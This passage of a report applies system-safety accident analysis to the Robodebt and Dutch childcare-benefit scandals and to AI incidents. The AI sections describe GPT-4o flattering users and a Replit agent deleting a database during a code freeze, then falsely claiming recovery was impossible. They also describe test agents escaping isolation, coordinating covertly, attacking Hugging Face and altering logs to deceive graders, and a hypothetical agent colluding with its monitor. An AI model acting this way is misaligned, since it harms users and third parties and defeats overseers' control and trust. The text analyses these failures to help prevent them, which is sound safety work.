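The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at DHS had intentionally misled DSS officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The officials' process model therefore described a scheme that DHS was not building. The false assurance alone does not explain why that model lasted. The investigation also criticised a deputy secretary at DSS for failing to monitor whether DHS kept its word. Checking a few of the first debts would have revealed the averaging.

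The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had received a warning that averaging was contrary to the legislation, and that he took no step to make sure the departments prepared the changes to the law. The anti-corruption investigators concluded that he had not acted corruptly and could rely on his department. His portfolio's submission contained 51 proposals. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and ministers worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance. Much of this description comes from Morrison's evidence, which the investigators say nobody contradicted.

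They also considered what would have happened if he had asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. The question would presumably have gone down through DSS to the officials who had changed their minds, and they would have replied that they now understood the scheme better. This is speculation, but it helps an analyst see that recommending that ministers ask more questions would achieve little if the same misinformed people answered them. Ministers needed a second source, such as a legal opinion from outside the two departments.

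By the end of 2016, the scheme was attracting public criticism, and in 2017 the tribunal began to give clear feedback, ruling that DHS could not legally enforce the debts because the calculation was unreliable. DHS rejected the reasoning and carried on. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the cases would have become public if either department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier. By not appealing, they avoided the publicity and a ruling that would have been harder to ignore.

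The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had never read one of the main rulings. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and her branch of 400 people could not read them all. The department had no dependable way to distinguish a ruling about one person's payslips from a ruling that the whole method was unlawful, which is the useful finding for an analyst.

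The Ombudsman began an investigation in January 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the deputy secretary at DSS intentionally misled or attempted to mislead him, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first reply. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with legislative and policy requirements, and DHS, which had paused it in January, restarted it. The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt in early 2017. DHS also hired the consultants PwC to help with the scheme's practical problems, but never took delivery of PwC's critical report.

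In 2018, a private law firm's advice to DSS cast doubt on the scheme's lawfulness, according to Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine*. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, said in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Averaging stopped shortly afterwards, almost five years after the first legal warning.

The people who received warnings from lawyers, tribunal members and DHS's own analysis had reasons not to pass them on, so a recommendation for "more feedback" would miss the problem. The anti-corruption investigators describe a rushed timetable and a senior manager who put unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme. The Royal Commission describes public servants who knew how much the government wanted savings. An analyst would look for feedback channels that the people receiving the warnings could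 not block.

### How far the recommendations repair the controls

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations, which can serve as the improvement programme in the last step of a CAST. Several address specific breaks in the chain:

- Each new budget proposal must state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that point, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with the advice.
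- Departments must finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they decided not to.
- DHS's successor, Services Australia, must identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and the new tribunal should publish such decisions.
- Heads of departments must have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

By February 2026, the government had told the anti-corruption investigators that it had implemented the recommendations about the Ombudsman and most of those about budget proposals and government lawyers. Those changes would make a repeat harder, but a lawyer can assess only the scheme that officials describe. In March 2015, a lawyer who had been told that the scheme did not use averaging might have approved it. Officials could attach a worked example to each proposal, showing how the calculation affects someone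 who worked for half the year. The example would list 26 fortnightly figures, which would make averaging much harder to disguise than it is in policy language.

The recommendations about automation are weaker. They ask the government only to "consider" a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them, so there is no clear way to tell when either recommendation has been met. Chaney (2026), a member of the federal parliament, was still calling for such a framework in March 2026 in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

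The Australian Government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, fully or in principle. The only other one, which is unnumbered, would reduce the secrecy of Cabinet documents. Less secrecy would have helped in this case, because outsiders who knew how DHS calculated debts could have compared its method with the description that ministers approved.

None of the 57 recommendations requires a regular count of wrong debts. An analyst could add a requirement that independent staff recalculate a random sample of debts from payslips each month. The error rate would be published, and DHS's successor would have to stop sending demands if the rate exceeded a set limit. The department made a similar comparison in 2014, but the result did not stop the scheme.

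### Three control problems in the Dutch tax authority

The Dutch scandal involved trained models as well as rules and lists. Enbergs (2024), in *Controlling the Point of Emergence*, describes how the tax authority suspected families of fraud because of small paperwork errors, or without substantive evidence, and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Some parents went bankrupt, and in the worst cases they lost custody of their children. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government promised a standard payment of €30,000 to those it had unjustly accused.

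In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied STPA to the processes the tax authority used at the time and identified three problems that safety engineers would recognise from other industries.

**Several divisions controlled one database without coordinating.** The authority used a central system, known by its Dutch initials FSV, to record signals of possible fraud. Different divisions dealt with individuals, small businesses and benefits, and each added and updated signals by its own standards. Caseworkers couldn't tell who had entered a signal, changed it or acted on it. Staff also sent some signals to other government bodies before anyone had verified them, so a later correction might not reach everyone who had seen the original.

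One remedy would be to have a single owner set the standard for an entry, and to record every change. Enbergs points out that the system's formal owner was one of the divisions that used it, and suggests that a neutral owner might have balanced the divisions' needs better.

**The authority used data from a watch list to train the models that directed caseworkers' attention to the people on it.** The list contained people whom the authority suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any signal about someone on the list and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models, an example of the retraining loops described earlier. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

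In an invented example, 100 people are on the list and 100 are off it, and 10 in each group have made a mistake. Caseworkers check everyone on the list and one in ten of the others, so they find 10 mistakes in the first group and about one in the second. A model trained on these results, with no correction for the number of checks, would estimate that people on the list are about ten times as likely to make mistakes. Testing the model on data from the same list would appear to confirm this estimate.

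Random checks of people not on the list would provide a fair comparison. An expiry date for each listing would limit the harm even if nobody corrected the model, because the authority would need new evidence to keep someone on the list.

A checkbox labelled "1x1" meant that a caseworker had to assess a person's applications individually. Staff at the national debt collection centre believed it meant proven fraud, and refused personal payment plans to people whose box was ticked. Some of these people had unknowingly submitted a faulty return.

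The collectors had no direct access to FSV, only lists drawn from it, so they saw the mark without the record behind it. Training them in what "1x1" meant would help until the staff changed. A clearer fix would be to replace the mark with separate entries for "needs a manual check", "suspected" and "proven", and require a decision by a named person before anyone could select "proven".

Of the three, the checkbox best shows why testing an algorithm by itself is not enough. Even a perfectly accurate risk model would have sent some people for a manual check, and the collectors would still have treated them as fraudsters.

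### Why Enbergs chose STPA, and what CAST would have changed

Enbergs acknowledges that CAST would probably have explained the scandal better. But the aim was to design safeguards for other welfare systems, and several investigations had already examined what happened. STPA also covers unsafe control actions that played no part in a particular event, so it gives designers a longer list of things to prevent.

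That is a sound reason, but the choice affects what the results can show. One hazard on Enbergs's list is that parts of the organisation had different mental models of the process. In a CAST, investigators would start from this hazard and examine the debt collection centre. They would ask who told the collectors what "1x1" meant and when, whether anyone at the benefits division saw how many payment plans the collectors refused, and whether a collector ever questioned the mark and what answer they got.

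Answering these questions would require interviews or internal messages. Enbergs worked from official documents and news reports, using a language model to find and summarise relevant passages. The details about the checkbox and the average stay on the watch list come from a PwC investigation.

An analyst using CAST would also have put more weight on the people who made the policy. Enbergs describes how the Dutch parliament demanded tougher enforcement after a case of organised benefit fraud, and how the Council of State, one of the country's highest administrative courts, allowed the authority to reclaim the full benefit when a claim was partly wrong. But the STPA treats policy largely as a given outside the system, which suits a designer who cannot change the law. To explain the scandal, an analyst would need to ask why the court accepted full repayment for so long and what it knew about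 the families.

The exclusion reflects Enbergs's purpose, not a limit in STPA. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, by Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, applies STPA to two other Dutch benefit agencies and includes lawmaking among the possible unsafe control actions.

Enbergs and colleagues say their study demonstrates that STPA is effective at identifying complex interactions. The study shows that STPA can describe these interactions in terms that suggest repairs. It does not show whether STPA would have found them in 2013, because the researchers, unlike the STPA team at the fertiliser plant, already knew the outcome.

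### Citizens as things to be controlled

The word "control" is uncomfortable when applied to a welfare system, because many control diagrams would put the recipients at the bottom, where an engineer would put a reactor. The first of the six losses that Segeren and colleagues list is a citizen's unjust use of benefits, whether malicious or accidental. A department that cared mainly about that loss could use the same method to hunt for fraud more efficiently, placing every constraint on the recipients.

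The word can also make a political wrong look like a technical fault. Ministers wanted savings from people with little power to resist, and some officials hid facts that might have stopped the scheme. If an analyst records this as "inadequate feedback", the people responsible may escape blame, and the public may conclude that a better process would have solved the problem.

Drawing the diagram differently answers part of the first objection. In the Robodebt table, the state's debt-raising is the controlled process, and recipients are among the controllers. This also changes the recommendations, because the analyst asks how a person who receives a false demand could stop it, rather than how DHS could get people to respond to letters. For example, the Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia should not start or continue recovery while someone is disputing a debt, unless the law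 expressly allows it.

Dobbe, a co-author of both Dutch studies, argues more broadly for using system safety in public administration. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that model design alone cannot make an automated system safe, because harm also depends on how people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. Safety engineers have decades of experience with such problems, but public bodies have barely used it. The misread checkbox supports this view, since it was not a model error and no single division could have seen the failure from its own records.

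That argument is convincing about diagnosis, but it doesn't settle what a welfare system should try to achieve, as Segeren and colleagues acknowledge. They note that system safety developed in fields such as aviation, where people largely agree about what is unsafe. In Dutch welfare, political attention moved from fraud and efficiency in the early 2010s to careful treatment of citizens by the early 2020s, and has recently begun to move back. The researchers found it difficult to write specific safety constraints and left them out of their study.

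The study proposes starting with an actor analysis, which maps each organisation's goals, beliefs and powers. In the case it examined, this analysis showed that interest groups had little formal power and that the new coordinating supervisor for algorithms had none. An ordinary control diagram could easily give that supervisor a box and an arrow, suggesting a control that did not exist. Adding the actor analysis looks worthwhile, although the study does not test whether it leads to better decisions.

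The objection about intent is harder to answer, because CAST asks analysts to start by assuming that people meant to do a good job. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known Robodebt was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later found dishonesty, and anti-corruption investigators found that two of the six people referred to them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. An analyst who had kept to the assumption throughout would have been wrong about those two. The assumption is a good way to begin an interview, but analysts have to drop it when the evidence contradicts it.

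Once there is evidence of deception, the analyst has to recommend controls that work even when someone is lying. For example, an Ombudsman who can search a department's files depends less on officials answering his letters honestly. The anti-corruption investigators made findings against two people and also listed the conditions that contributed, including the timetable, the pressure and the "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme. They did not refer either person for prosecution, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. A CAST analysis could not have made those admissions admissible, and its findings about the timetable would not have been a substitute for prosecution.

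Robodebt broke the law, so an analyst could take the safety constraint from a statute. In the Dutch case, an analyst who used the law as the standard of safety would have missed one of the most damaging parts of the system, the demand for full repayment, because the Council of State had approved it. Somebody has to decide that ruining a family over a small error is an unacceptable loss, whatever the courts currently allow. CAST leaves that decision to the system's stakeholders, who in a welfare system include the recipients. Recipients' representatives should therefore help to write the list of losses before the analyst models the control structure.

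## Language-model and AI agent failures

Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, and anyone who knew the rule could check the result. A language model, by contrast, may give different answers to the same question on different days. An agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps, can also take actions that nobody listed in advance.

Nobody appears to have published a CAST analysis of an incident involving a language model or an AI agent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) gives NASA missions, the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis as examples of earlier uses of CAST. The three analyses below are therefore illustrations, based on what the companies, a customer and outside investigators published.

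### The nearest published work

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for its own research without knowing how far to trust it. The agent can change the company's code and browse the web, and the main hazard is that it sends the code outside the company.

In the control structure, many controllers oversee this one agent. A weaker model that the company does trust checks the agent's work for anything suspicious. A second copy of the agent also checks it, although the two copies might collude. Connecting software passes suspicious work to a human auditor, and the team that maintains these safeguards can shut everything down.

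Some of the unsafe control actions resemble what happened at OpenAI a year later. In one, the safeguards team delays a shutdown because managers want the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent hides information in ordinary files so that it survives a memory reset. The study's 18 hazards also include unauthorised communication channels. However, a long list will eventually match some incident, and Mylius's diagram doesn't represent hundreds of agents working together.

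Mylius argues that a company with an STPA on file could start a CAST quickly after an incident, because both methods use the same diagram. This is reasonable, but the old diagram shows only what the company thought it had built. An analyst should check it against the records before relying on it, and report any differences as findings.

The other study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, has a simpler control structure. The controller is a person or team, such as the staff of a company that sells an AI service, and the AI is part of the controlled process. Staff can change the AI's standing instructions, replace the model, add safeguards or shut it down. According to the study, this control could fail if staff react too slowly or are unwilling to switch off something the business depends on, or if the AI manipulates the feedback they receive.

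The study tests its list on a fictional intelligence agency whose agents search chats for bomb threats. For accidents, it repeats Leveson's advice to look at how controls weakened over time. It leaves out the managers and regulators above the controller, as well as interactions between agents. Together, these make up much of what an analyst would need for the July 2026 incident.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

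On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained what had happened in two 2025 posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The loss in a CAST analysis would be harm to someone who acts on bad advice, for example by stopping a medicine. OpenAI mentioned mental health and risky behaviour as concerns but described no injured user, so an analyst might treat the episode as a near miss. The hazard is that ChatGPT endorses a false belief or a dangerous plan when the user relies on its answer. OpenAI already had a constraint against this, because its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests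 measured sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models with rewards from several sources, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the reward, the honest answer wins:

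honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

Now another team adds a new signal that also counts for 20 per cent and favours flattery just as much. The main signal's share falls to 60 per cent:

honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

flattering: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

Each team could have tested its own change separately and found that the honest answer scored higher. Someone also has to test the changes together, using a measure that doesn't come from the same ratings.

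| Controller | Role in the hazard | Feedback it had | Why this seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | Added user ratings to the reward | Good results for each separate change | A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong |
| Test designers | Had no release test for sycophancy | Good results on the existing tests | Research on related behaviour had not yet reached the release process |
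| Expert testers | Did not identify the problem as sycophancy | Their own impression that the model seemed slightly off | They were more concerned about its tone and style |
| Those who approved the release | Released the update despite the testers' doubts | Good test results, and a small trial in which users liked the model | Two sets of figures against a vague impression |

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the training, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well. People also rate an answer within seconds, but someone who quits a job on ChatGPT's advice may not regret it for months. OpenAI acknowledged that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

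OpenAI also said that releasing the update was the wrong decision. An analyst would want to know who made the decision, what deadline they faced, and whether a tester could have asked for a delay, but OpenAI didn't explain any of this.

The company promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try new versions earlier, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block a release over a behaviour problem that it could not measure. This last promise matters most because the next fault may also lack a test. To keep it, the company needs to name someone who can refuse a release even when the figures look good. The sycophancy test is fairly easy to build. Testers can show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and see whether its assessment changes.

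OpenAI's controls worked better after the release. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day they began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could do this because OpenAI still had that version and somebody had the authority to bring it back.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to Lemkin's public posts, he had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze. The agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results and that he could not restore the data, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

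The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent's access rights still allowed it to change the live database. The missing constraint, which belonged outside the model, was that an agent must not be able to change a live database unless a person approves that change through a separate control. An analyst who stopped at "the agent ignored its instructions" would probably recommend firmer instructions instead.

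Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, easier recovery from backups, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing the code. Separation is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the agent misunderstands the user, while the planning mode helps only if the user switches it on.

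The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model trained on human writing can produce "I panicked" without having been in any state like panic. The agent wrote the explanation afterward, in reply to an upset customer, when an apology was a likely response whatever the cause. An analyst can still use it as a lead. If empty query results did trigger the deletion, copies of the agent restarted from the same point with normal results should not repeat it. The log should record which command ran, so the analyst doesn't need the agent's account for that.

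The false statement about recovery could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. A user in his position needs to see the state of the backups in a display that the agent does not write.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Lemkin was supervising one agent, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands at once to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

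*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, produced the reconstruction after six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gives its own account in two documents, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

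| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, left notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software; some reached the internet | One team noticed both kinds of activity in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the server during a hacking test | Responders traced an alert to the test and the message board, and advised that the run could continue |
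| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, which erased the board, and restarted the tests; the leaders of the response did not know about the board or its significance |
| 8–13 July | Built a new board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Continued working against OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
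| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led investigators to the agents, and the next day to the link with Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. A CAST analyst would start with the advice of 27 June and ask why continuing seemed reasonable. An alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the hacking test was working normally. If so, the responders needed a rule distinguishing attacks on the assigned target from attacks on the company's own equipment, with an automatic stop for the latter.

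The repair in early July addressed the server's known weaknesses but not the agents' behaviour. The agents had a new board a day after the tests resumed.

The tasks themselves contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to go outside their limits. One missing constraint is that an agent must stop and report when a task appears impossible. OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards agents for doing so, and it could also have removed or labelled the unsolved tasks.

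The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would mark their work. They had soon worked out the hidden codes from public material, but a paper about the test led them to believe that the marking software would check how they had obtained each code. Wijk and colleagues report that the software did not check this, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the codes. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, largely to find out how to fool the check they expected. In CAST terms, the agents had a wrong process model. Correcting it would have given them less reason to attack anyone, but it would be a poor remedy because OpenAI would have recorded cheating as skill.

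OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability. It was already using software to monitor the written reasoning of many other agents, but not these. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, although by then the company knew what to look for.

If somebody had responded to the warnings in May by stopping the training runs, the model behind most of the attack might also not have learned to look for other agents. It was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their limits, and that unauthorised sharing of data between agents rose during one of the runs.

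Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default, which is probably the most useful change in the list. The agents took about 30 hours to go from finding exposed Hugging Face credentials to running commands on Hugging Face's servers, so half an hour would have been quick enough if an alert had gone off. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

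### Controllers that appear while the system is running

An analyst usually draws one control structure for an accident, but in this incident the structure changed within days. A diagram of the tests on 7 July would have shown researchers, monitoring tools and many separate agents. By 11 July, some agents were assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, probably because an outside process shut them down.

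These coordinators were controllers by STAMP's definition, because they issued commands and used feedback to choose the next ones. But nobody had given them any authority. In one exchange, an agent hesitated because attacking a real company's systems was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

A CAST table has a column for each controller's responsibilities, which would be empty for a coordinator like this one. The analyst should therefore record the authority a controller was given separately from the authority others accepted from it. The difference between the two suggests the constraint that an agent must not treat another agent's message as permission. OpenAI is developing training to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

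After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender was authorised to give orders, so checking identities would not be enough.

An analyst can handle a changing structure by drawing it several times, preferably at moments when a person could have acted, such as the alert on 27 June and the restart on 7 July. Each diagram then shows what that person was actually in charge of. Drawing it for every hour would take far too long and add little.

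The analyst also has to group the agents, since a diagram with 700 boxes would be useless. It would be sensible to group them by role, into those that assigned work, those that carried it out and those that refused. OpenAI quotes agents that found the board, judged the attack unethical and left it alone. A refusal is useful feedback only if a person hears about it, so an analyst would ask whether these agents had any way to alert someone.

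### Channels that nobody planned

Control diagrams normally show the channels that designers intended. OpenAI lets some agents work together through an official tool, but most of these agents were supposed to be separate. They were connected because they could all read from and write to the server that supplied their software.

A CAST analysis of an agent incident needs a list of every place where one agent can leave something that another can find, including shared storage and public websites. Wijk and colleagues found that agents passed some files through outside services, though most of the traffic the researchers could trace went through the main board.

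Such a channel can also connect agents that never ran at the same time. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. An analyst who set the boundary around a single test or model would have missed this connection. OpenAI could give each test its own copy of any shared service and erase the copy afterwards, which would block this route while still letting agents install the software they need.

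OpenAI's staff lacked a channel they needed for sharing information about the message board. One team had noticed the board in May and responders knew about it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. Better isolation of agents would not fix this communication problem.

### A controlled process that works against its controller

STAMP has always covered wrong feedback, whether accidental, as when damaged wiring caused it on the Learjet, or deliberate, as when officials produced it in Robodebt. The wrong feedback from the agents at OpenAI was also deliberate. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and some succeeded on a small scale.

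In the observed cases, the agents were trying to deceive the grading software, not people. But accident investigators read the same kind of record, so the deception could mislead them too.

The published accounts also differ on what the tampering affected. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. An analyst would have to check whether they do before relying on either, because a monitor that reads an altered log can miss the next attack.

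The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's limits were in the way. Their actions can be explained without assuming they were hostile to OpenAI. A CAST analyst can still ask why each action seemed reasonable to the agent that took it, and the answer is often in the agent's written reasoning. The usual remedy for poor feedback is a better report from the controlled process, but this fails when the process is an agent that benefits from a false report. The feedback then has to come from a source the agent cannot change, such as a network log on a separate system.

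People in organisations also deceive their supervisors, so deception by an AI agent is not entirely new to CAST. The scale and speed are different, because an agent, unlike any Robodebt official, could be copied a thousand times or rewrite a department's files within seconds.

### The records an analyst needs

The July 2026 investigation had unusually good access and still lacked some basic information. A full CAST of an agent incident would need:

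- **Each agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, with a time for every action.** OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events.
- **Every message between agents, and who read it.** The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files on the main board. They had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there for the main week.
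- **The exact model, instructions, access rights and working budget of each agent.** Agents with larger budgets were more likely to take part in the board, so this information helps to explain why some joined.
- **Alerts and human decisions.** The record should show who saw each alert, what they understood and why they let the run continue.

The last of these is the hardest for an outsider to get. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, nearly all about the agents. The quality of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. The only account of the decision on 27 June is therefore OpenAI's own.

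According to The Decoder, METR says future investigations should also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's repairs would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. A CAST would add interviews with the people on call and their managers.

Even complete records would be too long for people to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, do much of the analysis. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand. Rerunning the analysis with another company's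 model would be a useful further check, as would having people read a random sample of the transcripts in full.

### AUDITA: one record for learning and liability

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a record designed for disputes about who caused an accident in a factory or warehouse where AI systems direct groups of robots. Each agent signs every message it sends, cites the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it expects. The system seals the messages so that any later change is detectable. The robot's maker, the operator, the insurer and the regulator can all check the same copy.

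After an accident, the software discards messages whose intended effects never happened. It then works out which of the remaining messages made a difference, and reruns events without them to confirm this. Each cause gets a grade:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages that, if changed, would have prevented the accident. W is the set of other messages that must stay fixed for that change to prevent it. The bars mean the number of messages in each set.

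Suppose two agents each order a robot arm to start while a worker is within its reach, and either order alone would have led to the injury. Preventing the injury requires cancelling both orders. X therefore contains both orders and W contains none, so each agent gets a grade of 1/2. The software can also grade an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to send a stop command. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to one.

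An engineer could use this to find the command that needs fixing. For liability, the report follows negligence law and covers whether an agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. In tests on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, Du and Chen cut the error in assigning responsibility to about a third of that of the usual method, which uses a language model as judge.

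The result would be a good starting point for a CAST because it shows who sent what and whether it mattered. It doesn't explain why the sender acted that way. The software also classes an agent as culpable only if it broke a duty that somebody had registered beforehand. If Replit had not registered the code freeze as a duty, the record could have shown that the agent caused the deletion without showing any breach. A CAST analyst would then ask why nobody had registered it.

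Du and Chen assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. All three assumptions would have been in doubt with OpenAI's agents, because the investigators could not run the main model and the agents had made their own channels and used other people's credentials. Du and Chen acknowledge that AUDITA cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel. It is therefore better suited to a warehouse where all commands pass through one system than to settings where agents can search for other routes.

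Using one record for both purposes also has a drawback. If the record could decide a lawsuit, a company has a reason to keep less of it, and its staff have a reason to say less about their own decisions. Automatic signing reduces this problem for messages between agents, as long as a regulator or contract specifies what the company must record. It doesn't help with the conversation among responders on 27 June. Investigators would probably learn more about that conversation from confidential interviews, kept separate from the evidence a court would use.

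## Choosing between CAST, AcciMap, FRAM and HFACS

The review *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* covers CAST, AcciMap, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) and the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Analysts using any of the four look for many contributors to an accident, from the people on the spot to their managers. But the methods lead analysts to record different things, so the choice of method affects which recommendations an AI company or a regulator receives.

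### How the other three methods work

Jens Rasmussen, whose work also influenced Leveson, introduced AcciMap in 1997. The analyst divides a page into horizontal bands, usually six, for the levels of the system that affect safety: government, regulators and industry associations, company management, technical and operational management, people's actions and the physical events around them, and equipment and surroundings. The analyst then puts each decision, action or condition that contributed to the accident in a box in its band and draws arrows to whatever it influenced. A reader can follow the arrows back from the accident to contributing factors such as a budget or a law.

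An AcciMap fits on one page, and people need little training to draw one. But Stanton points out that it shows decisions rather than the reasons for them, and that it has no fixed categories, so a lot depends on the analyst's judgement.

FRAM, which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, starts from ordinary work. People and machines rarely do a job the same way twice, and this variation is normal and necessary. Occasionally, several variations coincide and reinforce one another. The analyst lists the functions a system has to perform and draws each as a hexagon. The corners stand for the function's input, output, timing, resources, preconditions and whatever supervises it. Lines connect the output of one function to the corners of others. The analyst then describes how each function varies and looks for dangerous combinations.

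Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft its notes, and a doctor checks every draft. In this invented example, 20 drafts in 1,000 contain a dangerous error, and half of all visits are hurried. The doctor misses 5 per cent of the errors after an unhurried visit and 40 per cent after a hurried one. If the errors fall equally on both kinds of visit, the doctor misses 4.5 of the 20 on average:

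10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.5

But complicated patients might both cause more model errors and make the doctor hurry. If all 20 errors occur during hurried visits, the doctor misses 8 of them. The model's overall error rate and the doctor's way of checking haven't changed, so testing either one alone would miss the problem. A FRAM analyst could find it by asking what makes both the model's and the doctor's performance vary.

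Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed HFACS for aviation, basing it on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organisation's defences are slices of cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up. HFACS sorts these holes into four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Each level has subcategories, such as perceptual errors and routine violations under unsafe acts. The analyst reads the accident report and assigns each failing to a category. Researchers can then count the failings across many accidents to see which categories recur.

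### Stanton's comparison of eight methods

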